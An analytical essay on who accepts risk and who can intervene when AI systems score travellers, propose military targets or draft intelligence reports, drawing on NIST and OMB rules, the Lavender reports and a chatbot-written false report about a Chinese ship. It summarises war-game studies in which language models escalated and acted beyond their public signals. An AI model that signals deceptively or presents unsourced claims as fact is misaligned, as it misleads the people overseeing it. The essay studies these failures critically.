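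Unlike most metal detectors, models also change. If the developers retrain the scoring model every month, a threshold of 80 may let through different people in June than it did in January, and the manager's January approval probably doesn't cover them.

### What a threshold assumes

A decision threshold always implies a view about how bad each kind of error is, whether or not anyone has stated one. Let *p* be the probability that a traveller is a threat, C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative). Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If the agency acts, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it does nothing, its expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when

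*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is four times as bad, the agency should act when *p* is above 1/5. If it is 99 times as bad, the agency should act when *p* is above 1/100, even though up to 99 of every 100 people it acts against may be innocent. The computer scientist Charles Elkan derived a general version of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). In his milder example, a bank can reasonably refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

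In Elkan's scheme, the model assesses the risk by supplying *p*, the left side of the inequality. The costs on the right side come from outside the model and reflect what somebody has accepted. A developer who keeps the default setting is still accepting a particular balance of costs, because standard classifiers act at a probability of 0.5, which treats the two errors as equally bad. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the documentation for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that this default is "most likely not optimal for the task at hand".

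Even when someone writes the costs down, they can easily get them wrong. Elkan criticises a well-known bank dataset whose published costs measure lost profit and lost money from different baselines. A border agency could make a similar mistake by counting the harm a smuggler would do twice, as the cost of a miss and as the benefit of a catch. With a ratio of 1:4, this double counting would lower the threshold from 0.2 to 1/9, or about 0.11, and the agency would detain more people solely because of an accounting error.

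The value of *p* can also mislead. The engineer's score of 83 doesn't mean an 83 per cent chance of smuggling. Even a model that outputs probabilities may overstate the risk, because it may have learned from a sample in which threats were far more common than they are at an airport. Elkan proves a correction for this, which assumes that threats look the same in the sample as at the airport, and that innocent travellers do too. Suppose that half the people in the training sample were threats and the model gives a traveller a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one traveller in 10,000 is a threat, the corrected odds are 9 × (1/9,999), so the probability is about 1 in 1,100. That is below even a threshold of 0.01, though an official who saw "0.9" would think the case easily passed a threshold of 0.2.

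### A million travellers

Suppose that 1,000,000 people cross a border in a year and 100 of them are real threats. A screening system detects 90 per cent of the threats and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of everyone else. It misses ten threats and produces 10,089 alerts, of which 90 are true and 9,999 are false. A traveller with an alert therefore has about a 1 in 112 chance of being a threat.

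If officers know nothing else about a traveller, an alert doesn't justify detention when a miss is considered 4 times as bad as a wrongful detention, and doesn't quite justify it even at 99 times. An agency that detained everyone with an alert would be acting as though a miss were at least 111 times as bad (9,999 divided by 90).

The alert is still informative because it raises the probability of a threat from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 112, or about 0.9 per cent. Whether that is high enough depends on what the officers do next. Suppose that ten minutes of questions does 1 unit of harm to an innocent traveller, a night in detention does 200 and a missed threat does 1,000. The threshold for questioning, assuming that it would expose a real threat, is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. The threshold for detention is 200/1,200, or about 17 per cent. The alert therefore justifies questioning but not detention,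 and an official's approval of the system for choosing whom to question does not extend to choosing whom to detain.

The agency could also change the system's own threshold. The table gives invented but plausible results for the same model at different thresholds, assuming the agency detains everyone the system flags. One wrongful detention counts as 1 unit.

| Setting | Threats caught | Innocent people detained | Total cost if a miss counts as 4 | If a miss counts as 99 | If a miss counts as 1,000 |
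|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 0 | 0 | 400 | 9,900 | 100,000 |
| Strict | 60 | 1,000 | 1,160 | 4,960 | 41,000 |
| Original | 90 | 9,999 | 10,039 | 10,989 | 19,999 |
| Loose | 99 | 99,990 | 99,994 | 100,089 | 100,990 |

If a miss counts as 4, the agency does best without the system. If it counts as 99, the agency should use the strict setting, and if it counts as 1,000, the original setting. The model's assessment of each traveller is the same in every row where the agency uses the model. A technical team could fill in the whole table but would have no technical reason to prefer one of the last three columns.

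Several people contributed to these numbers, and some may not have realised it. The developers probably measured the detection rate on smugglers the agency had already caught, so it may be too high for those who are good at avoiding capture. Nobody knows whether there are 100 threats. Whoever set the threshold fixed the detection rate and the false alarm rate together, since lowering one lowers the other. The cost ratio may not appear in any document, although an auditor could estimate it from the threshold.

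The officer at the desk may know none of this. If 500 officers share the alerts, each gets about 20 a year, and roughly five officers in six see no real threat that year. They could reasonably conclude from experience that the alerts are always wrong. An officer who has heard only that the system catches 90 per cent of threats could make the opposite mistake and think that a flagged traveller is 90 per cent likely to be a threat. The agency could reduce both mistakes by printing on the alert its best estimate that about 1 in 112 people with this alert is a real threat.

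### Who signs

The US government has a formal role for accepting risk, though it comes from computer security. Under the *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), published by the US standards institute NIST, an "authorising official" decides whether the risk of running an information system is acceptable. Other staff test the system's protections and list the remaining weaknesses. The official reads their reports, consults the agency's senior risk officer, and then approves the system, perhaps with conditions, or rejects it. Explicit acceptance of the risk "cannot be delegated to other officials within the organization".

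CSF Tools' *CA-6*, which reproduces the relevant NIST control, requires the official who accepts the risk to be a federal employee, so the contractor who built a system can't accept it. An agency can also require a joint decision with an official from another organisation. This would suit the border agency, since its own leaders gain from catching smugglers and lose little by detaining the wrong person.

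At one point NIST refers to an "automated authorization decision", meaning that a software tool can communicate the conditions of an approval, not that it can accept the risk. Approvals normally expire, but an agency with good continuous monitoring can replace the expiry date with regular reviews. Even then, the official remains responsible for "explicitly understanding and accepting the risk".

AI may make the understanding harder to guarantee. Raman told the Washington conference that the CIA was using AI to speed up the approval of its own systems, and added, "We certainly don't want to be slowed down by an accreditation process" (quoted in GovCIO Media). Much of the paperwork is tedious, and NIST encourages the use of automated tools to prepare it. But when AI assembles the package, the official's understanding depends on what it leaves out, just as the border official's depends on what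 the one-page summary leaves out. Stempfley, Letteer and Sienkiewicz (2026), all former defence technology officials, complain in *Stewards of Mission Risk* that people often see authorising officials as "simply a bureaucratic signature". They call this a misrepresentation, but faster paperwork could make it more accurate.

The NIST framework is mainly about security and privacy. A scoring model could be secure, keep its records confidential and still flag the wrong people. The White House memorandum M-25-21 therefore treats the risk of an AI use separately. For high-impact AI, the person accepting the risk must sign an impact assessment and see the comments of an independent reviewer from the agency who did not help develop the system.

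NIST expects a senior official to accept the risk, while OMB's memorandum tells agencies to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept AI risks and encourages them to choose people who answer for the results of the mission. Such people usually know the system better than a department head does, and they can decide faster. At the border agency, though, this could be the manager who set the threshold at 80, who has to show results on smuggling and never meets the people the agency has wrongly deported. That level is sensible for a translation tool but too low for detention, and OMB leaves each agency to decide which level is appropriate for each use.

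#### Waivers

M-25-21 also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive one or more of the minimum requirements for a specific high-impact system. The officer must first assess that system in its setting and find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this power to anyone more junior, must recertify each waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it, as far as the law allows.

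If an officer waives testing before use, the agency accepts a risk that nobody has measured, because it can't know the error rate. One ground for a waiver is that a requirement would make people less safe, which an auditor could check. Another is that the requirement would get in the way. That is true of most safety requirements, so the decision depends on how strictly the officer reads "unacceptable" and "critical". The National Archives has said it will grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", National Law Review reports.

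A survey of 28 agencies after the deadline of 3 April 2026 found almost none of these waivers in effect, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Energy had waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not class the tool as high-impact. Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency also reclassified some systems as not high-impact, which exempts them. Agencies may have used few waivers because they found the requirements manageable, but some may have preferred to reclassify because a named officer has to accept the risk of a waiver and renew the waiver every year.

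DHS has since given its chief AI officer broader power. A directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). One of those bans covers improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology objects that the officer can lift a ban without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, without notifying Congress or the public, and without setting an expiry date.

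A waiver must be consistent with the law and with government-wide policy, so OMB's rules on reporting and recertification presumably still apply when the department waives OMB's minimum requirements. Those rules don't seem to cover the department's extra bans. A ban is a decision in advance that a risk is unacceptable, but if one officer can reverse it alone, it works more like a default setting.

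M-25-21's exemption for national security systems applies here too, and OMB only encourages intelligence agencies to follow the minimum practices. Raman's employer therefore has to use other rules to decide who may accept the risk.

### Civilian deaths allowed in advance

Armed forces have long required more senior approval for more serious risks. The British Ministry of Defence's *SMP09* (2007), a safety procedure for military equipment, classes the worst category of risk as unacceptable unless there are exceptional reasons to go ahead. Going ahead also requires explicit written agreement at two-star level, the rank of a major general, explaining why the exposure is acceptable.

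Some forces apply the same idea to air strikes, using the number of civilians they expect to kill. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US commanders needed approval from the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. In July 2003, The New York Times reported that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and Rumsfeld had approved them all. The record of approvals alone doesn't show whether the commanders proposed only strong cases or the approval was a formality.

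Under a limit of this kind, the estimated number of deaths determines who decides. If the staff expect 29 deaths, a commander can decide, but if they expect 31, the decision goes to Washington. When AI produces the estimate, it therefore helps determine which human accepts the risk. A US policy of October 2024, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, prohibited agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people who were responsible for the estimates. It also called for senior approval of AI uses that pose significant risks, which is separate from the senior review that the Pentagon requires for some autonomous weapons.

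#### Lavender

The most serious reported case of people accepting risk in advance comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which began after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. *‘Lavender’*, Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine, describes an AI system of the same name that marked suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible targets. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI in the war told Abraham anonymously that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks, and that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians.

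According to the officers, staff checked several hundred of the names by hand about two weeks into the war and found roughly 90 per cent were correct. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. An extract in Longreads (2024) says the officers did not have to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone, or examine the raw intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male.

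If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were there by mistake. Checking each target's sex would have caught the women among them and almost nobody else. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could have approved the entire list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The officer who described the 20-second checks, quoted in The Guardian's *The Machine Did It Coldly*, claimed to have added nothing as a human except "a stamp of approval".

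The error rate also depended on who counted as an operative. One of Abraham's sources said the training data included employees of Hamas's internal security ministry, whom the source didn't consider fighters. If so, a name in the sample could count as correct even if the person wasn't a combatant.

The officers also said that in the early weeks they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior operative, and that commanders several times approved killing more than 100 for a senior one. Fortune (2024) reports that before the war the army had reserved such strikes for senior operatives. Abraham also found that the army bombed men in their homes as a first option. According to The Conversation, it used another system, Where's Daddy?, to detect when they had returned home, often to their families.

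The earlier threshold rule needs an extra term here, because the strike kills bystanders even if Lavender has identified the right man. Let *V* be the value a commander places on killing a real operative, *H* the harm of killing someone wrongly identified, and *D* the expected harm to bystanders. A strike comes out ahead only if

*pV* > (1 − *p*)*H* + *D*.

If each wrongful or bystander death counts as 1, *p* is 0.9 and *D* is 15, the lower of the two limits, then 0.9*V* must be more than 15.1. The commander would therefore have to consider one junior operative's death worth about 17 civilian lives. With perfect identification the figure would still be 15, so at the limit a more accurate Lavender would hardly have changed the risk that commanders accepted. Most strikes may have fallen below the limit, and the laws of war forbid attacks in which the expected civilian harm is excessive compared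 with the military advantage, rather than using a sum like this.

According to the officers, people did accept the risk. Senior commanders had the authority to accept it, had seen an error rate, and chose the limits on civilian harm, though none of this makes the choice lawful or right. The officer with 20 seconds per name signed off on a decision that somebody else had already made. Which of them should answer for a wrongful strike is a separate question.

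The Israeli military disputes most of this. In a statement quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System ‘Lavender’ to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets*, it describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It also says it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and that analysts must independently verify each target. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the military rejects "outright" the claim that it has a policy to kill tens of thousands of people, but doesn't appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

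The officers give detailed accounts and say they used the system, but they are anonymous, and most published versions trace back to the same six people. Human Rights Watch (2024) could not document when and where the army used its digital tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. Both sides could be partly right, since the army may have had a rule requiring independent verification while officers under pressure spent 20 seconds on a name. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, suggests that such short checks probably came from automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve many targets. Time-stamped records of which files each analyst opened would settle much of the disagreement.

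## Who judges intent

Before an official can weigh the risk of admitting the engineer, somebody has to judge why the engineer is travelling (attributed intent). Somebody also has to decide what the border screening is for (its purpose). The minister chooses the purpose, so a sincere minister who says it is to stop arms smuggling can't be mistaken about it, whereas an analyst who says that the engineer means to smuggle arms easily can be. An agency that promises that people "decide the intent" is therefore claiming that they have both the authority to set the purpose and the skill to judge the engineer's intent.

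### When a count replaces the purpose

Armies state the purpose of an operation because plans go wrong. A captain ordered to hold a bridge so that refugees can cross may leave once they have crossed somewhere else, but one who knows only that the bridge must be held will stay and may lose soldiers for nothing.

A targeting or scoring system usually pursues a goal its developers can count, as a proxy for the real purpose. Suppose an army wants to stop rocket fire on a town, and its analysts have 100 hours a week. Finding a low-ranking fighter takes one hour, and removing him prevents one rocket. Finding a launch crew takes ten hours, and removing it prevents 30. A system that maximises the number of targets will propose 100 fighters, which would prevent 100 rockets. Spending the same 100 hours on ten launch crews would prevent 300. The first plan would still look ten times as productive in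 the weekly report, and it would require ten times as many strikes, each of which could harm bystanders.

Long before AI, American commanders in Vietnam measured progress by counting enemy dead, which gave units a reason to inflate the count and to include civilians in it. AI makes the count much easier to raise. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reports that American forces chose thousands of targets with AI's help and overlooked a note that one of them was a school. A preference for quantity could explain this error, but so could a shortage of specialists, even if no one had lost sight of the purpose. The site quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI targeting, who describes targeting as a career field that withered over two decades and says that by 2017 it was hard to find people to do it.

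Language models may help somewhat here because, unlike scoring models, they can read the paragraph that explains an operation's purpose. But the staff still have to check whether the rockets have stopped. If their superiors ask only for the number of targets, a model with more information will probably just help the staff supply that number.

### Why behaviour doesn't settle it

Attributed intent is harder, because people with different aims often do the same things. A standard result in probability, Bayes' rule, shows how much a piece of behaviour should change an analyst's mind:

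odds after = odds before × P(behaviour | hostile) / P(behaviour | innocent).

The last two terms are the probability that a hostile person would behave this way and the probability that an innocent one would. Suppose one passenger in 10,000 is an arms courier, and half of all couriers fly to the engineer's town three times a year, as does one in 1,000 of the other passengers. The trips are 500 times as common among couriers, so they raise the probability that this passenger is a courier from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 21.

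Now suppose the analyst learns about the phone masts. Perhaps half of the innocent engineers who service masts in that region make the same trips. If such engineers are no more likely than anyone else to be couriers, the ratio falls to 1 from 500 and the probability returns to 1 in 10,000. The engineer's behaviour is the same in both calculations, but the probability changed because somebody thought of a better innocent explanation. The agency's model couldn't account for that explanation because its database has no employment records.

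Deception also distorts this ratio by making hostile activity look innocent. A smuggling ring that knows which travel patterns raise the score can recruit people who have a good reason to travel. States do this too. Egypt repeatedly massed troops near the Suez Canal in 1973, and Israel mobilised at considerable cost that spring for an attack that didn't come. When the troops massed again in October, Israeli intelligence chiefs judged that it was probably another exercise, and Egypt attacked. A model trained on the earlier build-ups could easily have made the same mistake, since none of them had led to an attack.

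Past data are also scarce for the events that matter most. A bank can train a fraud model on millions of cases because customers report charges they didn't make, but there is no comparable record of nuclear attacks. The labels are also a problem. A file typically records what analysts concluded about a person, not what the person meant to do, so a model trained on such files learns to predict the analysts' conclusions.

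### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military. A chatbot had helped to write the report, which described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on anonymous sources.

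The original intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, according to Menon (2026) in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on both public information and classified intercepts, and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then had AI rewrite its answer in the usual format for intelligence reports.

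Some retellings reverse the analyst's role. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says the analyst discovered that AI had generated the report. CNN's own wording, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), makes clear that the analyst produced the report and that officials caught the error on closer examination.

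Commanders received a report "formatted like any other" (The Maritime Executive, *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*) and treated it as accurate. Armed personnel prepared to board, and military aircraft took off. Just before the operation, officials reviewed the underlying intelligence, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, suggests that the familiar format made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

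The published accounts don't explain why the officials looked again. The safeguard worked, though alarmingly late, if someone always checks the underlying intelligence before a boarding, but there was hardly a safeguard if one official just happened to be curious. The analyst and the commanders were already humans in the loop, and each could have stopped the report or the operation earlier.

Other parts of the story are also uncertain. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so the claim that the report was "entirely false" depends on one source. The same source said that the episode "almost started a war", which may be too strong. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that US special forces had boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and seized military-related cargo on its way from China to Iran, and no war followed. Boarding a Chinese vessel during a war with Iran would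 have been more dangerous, but nobody can say how China would have responded. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, did not immediately comment. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) notes that nobody has identified the chatbot, which could have been a commercial product or one built for the government.

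The error about the cargo may also have involved a judgment of intent. Many parts that a nuclear programme needs, such as pumps, valves and pressure gauges, also have ordinary industrial uses, so calling one a "component of a nuclear weapons programme" attributes a purpose to whoever ordered it. CNN didn't report whether the ship was carrying such parts. If it was, the phrase contained a judgment of intent that readers probably took for a fact, much like "courier activity" in the engineer's file.

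### Petrov and the Vincennes

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were unusually bad, as Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov reported a false alarm to his superiors. He was right, because the system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches.

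Petrov's decision took nerve, but he also had reasons for it. Ground radar showed nothing, and he didn't fully trust the satellite system, which he knew was new. He also reasoned about intent, since he expected a country starting a nuclear war to launch hundreds of missiles, not five. Bayes' rule shows how much this last point could matter. Suppose the alarm alone had led him to put the probability of an attack at 50 per cent. If one real attack in 100 would begin with only five missiles, but half of all malfunctions would look like that, the probability falls to about 2 per cent. Those numbers are invented, and Petrov himself was much less sure, later putting his chances of being right at about even.

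Petrov's story supports a narrower conclusion than the one people often draw from it, that a human must stay in the loop. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. People also remember him because he was right, and an officer who dismissed a genuine alarm for equally good reasons would look reckless.

The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite error on 3 July 1988. The American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The crew had about seven minutes. Some of them reported that an F-14 fighter was descending toward the ship and accelerating, and the captain ordered the missile launch that killed all 290 people on board the airliner.

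The ship's own recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. A US Navy investigation led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty concluded that stress and fixation on the task had probably led crew members to distort the data, without realising it, to fit the attack they expected. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate, tracked the same aircraft and did not consider it a threat.

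In the crew's defence, a civilian code doesn't prove civilian intent, because a military aircraft can transmit one too, and the airliner had not answered the ship's radio warnings. But the altitude needed no interpretation, because the ship's Aegis combat system was measuring the aircraft's position. The crew had to judge the aircraft's intent themselves, and that judgement then led them to misread the measurements.

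Petrov checked the alarm against his expectation of how an attack would begin, and it didn't match. The Vincennes crew didn't test the reports at all because they expected an attack. In both cases, a useful rule would have been to ask what else could produce the same picture and what evidence would distinguish the explanations. The ship's crew could have gathered that evidence by reading the altitude aloud twice, several seconds apart.

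### What an intelligence report is supposed to show

US intelligence agencies have written rules meant to make analysts address these questions. Intelligence Community Directive 203 was issued in 2007, after agencies had wrongly judged that Saddam Hussein's Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and was reissued in 2015. It requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain how uncertain they are, separate the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments, and consider alternative explanations.

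The directive also fixes the meaning of words for probability. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, for example, and "unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent. Confidence is how good the basis for a judgment is, which is separate from probability. Someone can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and low confidence in a 50 per cent estimate that a distant factory makes weapons. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

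A fluent summary can hide both the sourcing and the uncertainty. Suppose an intercept likely refers to this ship, the listed part is likely of a type used in uranium enrichment, and the buyer likely works for a weapons programme. If each claim has a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 34 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), which is "unlikely" on the directive's scale. A language model asked for a clear summary may still state as fact that the ship is carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

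Human authors also drop caveats, but they usually know which ones. When a chatbot merges a public shipping record with a classified intercept, the analyst may not know which of them supports the conclusion, or whether either does. If the analyst then asks AI to put the answer into the standard format, it will look reviewed even if nobody has checked it. Officials therefore needed to know AI's part in the ship report, but they had to discover it themselves. If they had read on the first page that a chatbot had made the connection, somebody might have opened the intercepts before the aircraft took off.

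Some tools are designed to preserve the sourcing. Fortune (2024) reports that Osiris, which the CIA developed for analysts across the US intelligence agencies, writes annotated summaries of open-source material. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, nonetheless advised treating generative models as a "crazy, drunk friend". Annotations make checking quicker, but the analyst still has to open the source and see whether it supports the summary. CNN's sources described pressure to produce more reports as a growing risk, and an analyst under that pressure has a reason to skip the check.

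Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate the ship incident and a strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform reportedly used outdated geographical data. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their demand that "strong tradecraft standards" keep AI-generated errors out of every report that agencies distribute. No standard can achieve that, since human analysts have never kept all their own errors out either. It would be more practical to require each important claim to link to the intelligence behind it and a named person to confirm that they read it. According to Schuler, the Pentagon's principles already call for AI to be traceable, but CNN found no single standard for verifying AI output.

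The problem may be more serious higher up the chain of command. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that leaders could gain false confidence in their information as AI spreads through sensors, conventional weapons platforms and intelligence systems. The United States and China have both endorsed keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, but that pledge would not prevent this, because a president could make the launch decision alone and still rely on a summary like the one about the ship.

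### Models in simulated crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models handle an opponent's intentions in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, sent a public signal and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

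At least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon (a smaller one for use on or near a battlefield) in 95 per cent of the games. Full strategic attacks were rare. No model surrendered or fully gave way, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

The results on deception are more relevant here. When the stakes were low, Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it had signalled, which built trust. As the conflict grew, its actions went further than its signals, and its rivals were slow to adjust. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a deadline. A rival that judged either model by its earlier behaviour would have been wrong at the most dangerous point, as Israel was in 1973. In 86 per cent of games, the simulation also produced accidents that made an action more severe than the model had chosen, and a rival could easily mistake such an accident for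 a deliberate choice.

These results don't show that an AI adviser would start a nuclear war. No lives were at stake in the simulation, the designer included nuclear weapons among the options, and none of the three models is its maker's newest. No human players took part for comparison. Max Lamparth and colleagues had compared people with models in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), using 214 national security experts and an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. They found considerable overall agreement between the two groups, although the models could be more aggressive.

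In their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Benjamin Jensen, Ian Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested models as advisers rather than players. They gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios covering escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend milder action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

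That last result concerns what a model advises each country to do, so it isn't direct evidence of how the model would interpret China's intentions. But it suggests that a country's name can change the model's answer, which an agency could test by swapping the names in a report and running it through the model again. Two commands using different chatbots could also get different advice about the same ship.

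Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* quotes one researcher as saying that AI seems to understand "escalation, but not de-escalation". That claim is slightly stronger than Payne's games support, since the models in them did sometimes step back. Models may tend to escalate because people write much more about crises that escalated than about those that died down, though nobody has established this.

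### Could a machine judge intent better than a person?

One argument for letting machines judge intent is that people often judge it badly. In 1993, US intelligence concluded that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea under American surveillance before inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. People also tend to assume that a rival thinks as they do. Under stress, they can get even basic facts wrong, as the Vincennes crew did when they misreported the altitude of a climbing aircraft. A machine that correctly reported the climb might have saved 290 lives.

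Machines can also infer intentions in some settings. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, an AI system that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Cicero predicted what other players would do, partly from their messages, and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game in an online league. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with 1,907 people on psychological tests of understanding other minds. GPT-4 matched or beat the human average at recognising false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but did worse at recognising when somebody had been tactless by accident.

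But those tests have answers that can be checked. A game of Diplomacy ends after a few hours, and the players find out who lied. Cicero's developers could also train it on data from more than 100,000 earlier games. The border agency learns nothing more about the engineer after removing them, and a navy that boards a ship learns what was in the hold but perhaps not what the buyer wanted it for. Without such feedback, nobody can show that a machine judges intent well, even if it does. Nor can anyone show that a human analyst does, and the analyst's confidence may rest on years of unchecked guesses.

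A model therefore seems able to judge intent in some cases. An agency can measure whether the model or an officer does better when cases are common and it later learns the truth, as when customs officers search every flagged container and a random sample of the others. If the model does better, relying on the officer's guess would mean searching more innocent people's goods for no benefit. Smugglers will adapt, so the agency would have to keep measuring. No such record exists for a rare event such as an attack by another state. A commander then has no good reason to defer to the model's conclusion, but can still use the model to look for innocent explanations that the staff have missed.

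Even if the machine were accurate, expelling the engineer for resembling past couriers would still be open to the objection that it treats them as a member of a category and gives them no chance to explain themselves. A human analyst who relies on a profile does the same thing, so the objection isn't specific to AI. It supports letting people answer a suspicion before the state acts on it, wherever that is safe. Officers at the gate could ask the engineer why they keep flying to that town, look in the bag and ring the employer, which would probably take ten minutes.

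## Who can intervene, and in time

Ten minutes of questions at the gate can help the engineer only if the officers have permission to delay the detention while they ask. Delay is one of five main forms of intervention, and an agency can assign each to a different person.

| Form | What it means | Who usually holds it | In the engineer's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding approval | Not giving the permission a proposal needs | The authorising official or commander | The official doesn't sign the order |
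| Overriding | Replacing the output with a different decision | The analyst or operator who handles the output | The analyst dismisses the alert despite the score of 83 |
| Delaying | Holding an action back to find out more | Whoever takes the next step | The gate officers ring the employer first |
| Aborting | Stopping an action already under way | The people carrying it out, and their commanders | An officer takes the engineer off the removal flight |
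| Suspending | Turning off the whole system, or one use of it | The official who approved the system, with its technicians | The agency stops scoring passengers until it has employment records |

Delaying a decision suits junior staff best, because they need only a good reason for doubt, not proof that the engineer is innocent. Suspending the system is much harder. The agency's head may have the authority to turn off the model but not know which contractor to call at three in the morning, while the contractor's technician could turn it off in a minute but lacks the authority. The agency also needs another way to sort passengers. If turning off the model would leave one analyst to sort 40,000 of them, the agency's head will probably leave it on.

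### If nobody does anything

People fail to intervene for ordinary reasons, such as a dead phone or a colleague's question at the wrong moment. If the system needs a person's approval to act, it then does nothing. That is the safer default for detention, because the engineer stays free if nobody signs the order. But with an incoming rocket, everybody could die while the operator looks for the right button.

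The default can also change partway through a removal. Nothing happens until the border official signs the order. After that, the detention, transfer and flight need no further approval and go ahead unless somebody stops them. The agency could require approval again by making each removal order lapse after a day unless the official reads what the engineer told the officers and then renews it.

An intervention works only if someone can notice the problem, check it, reach a person with authority, get a decision and pass it on in the time left. Suppose the engineer's flight leaves in three hours. The officers need 20 minutes to ring the employer and 40 to reach the official, who needs 30 to read the file. The order then takes 15 minutes to get to the airline. The total is 105 minutes, so the engineer stays. If the official is asleep and takes two and a half hours to reach, the total is 215 minutes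 and the plane has already left.

### 1,000 proposals a day

Reviewers run out of time much sooner when proposals arrive in bulk. A military system might propose 1,000 targets in 24 hours, roughly the rate reported for American forces using the Maven system on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. If, for illustration, 20 reviewers each work one 12-hour shift, they have 240 hours in total, or 14.4 minutes per proposal.

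That seems long compared with the 20 seconds per name that one officer described for Lavender, but it assumes that reviewers take no breaks and that proposals arrive evenly. If half of the proposals arrive within four hours, while ten reviewers are on duty, each proposal gets 4.8 minutes of review. If two people must check every target, each reviewer has 2.4 minutes per target.

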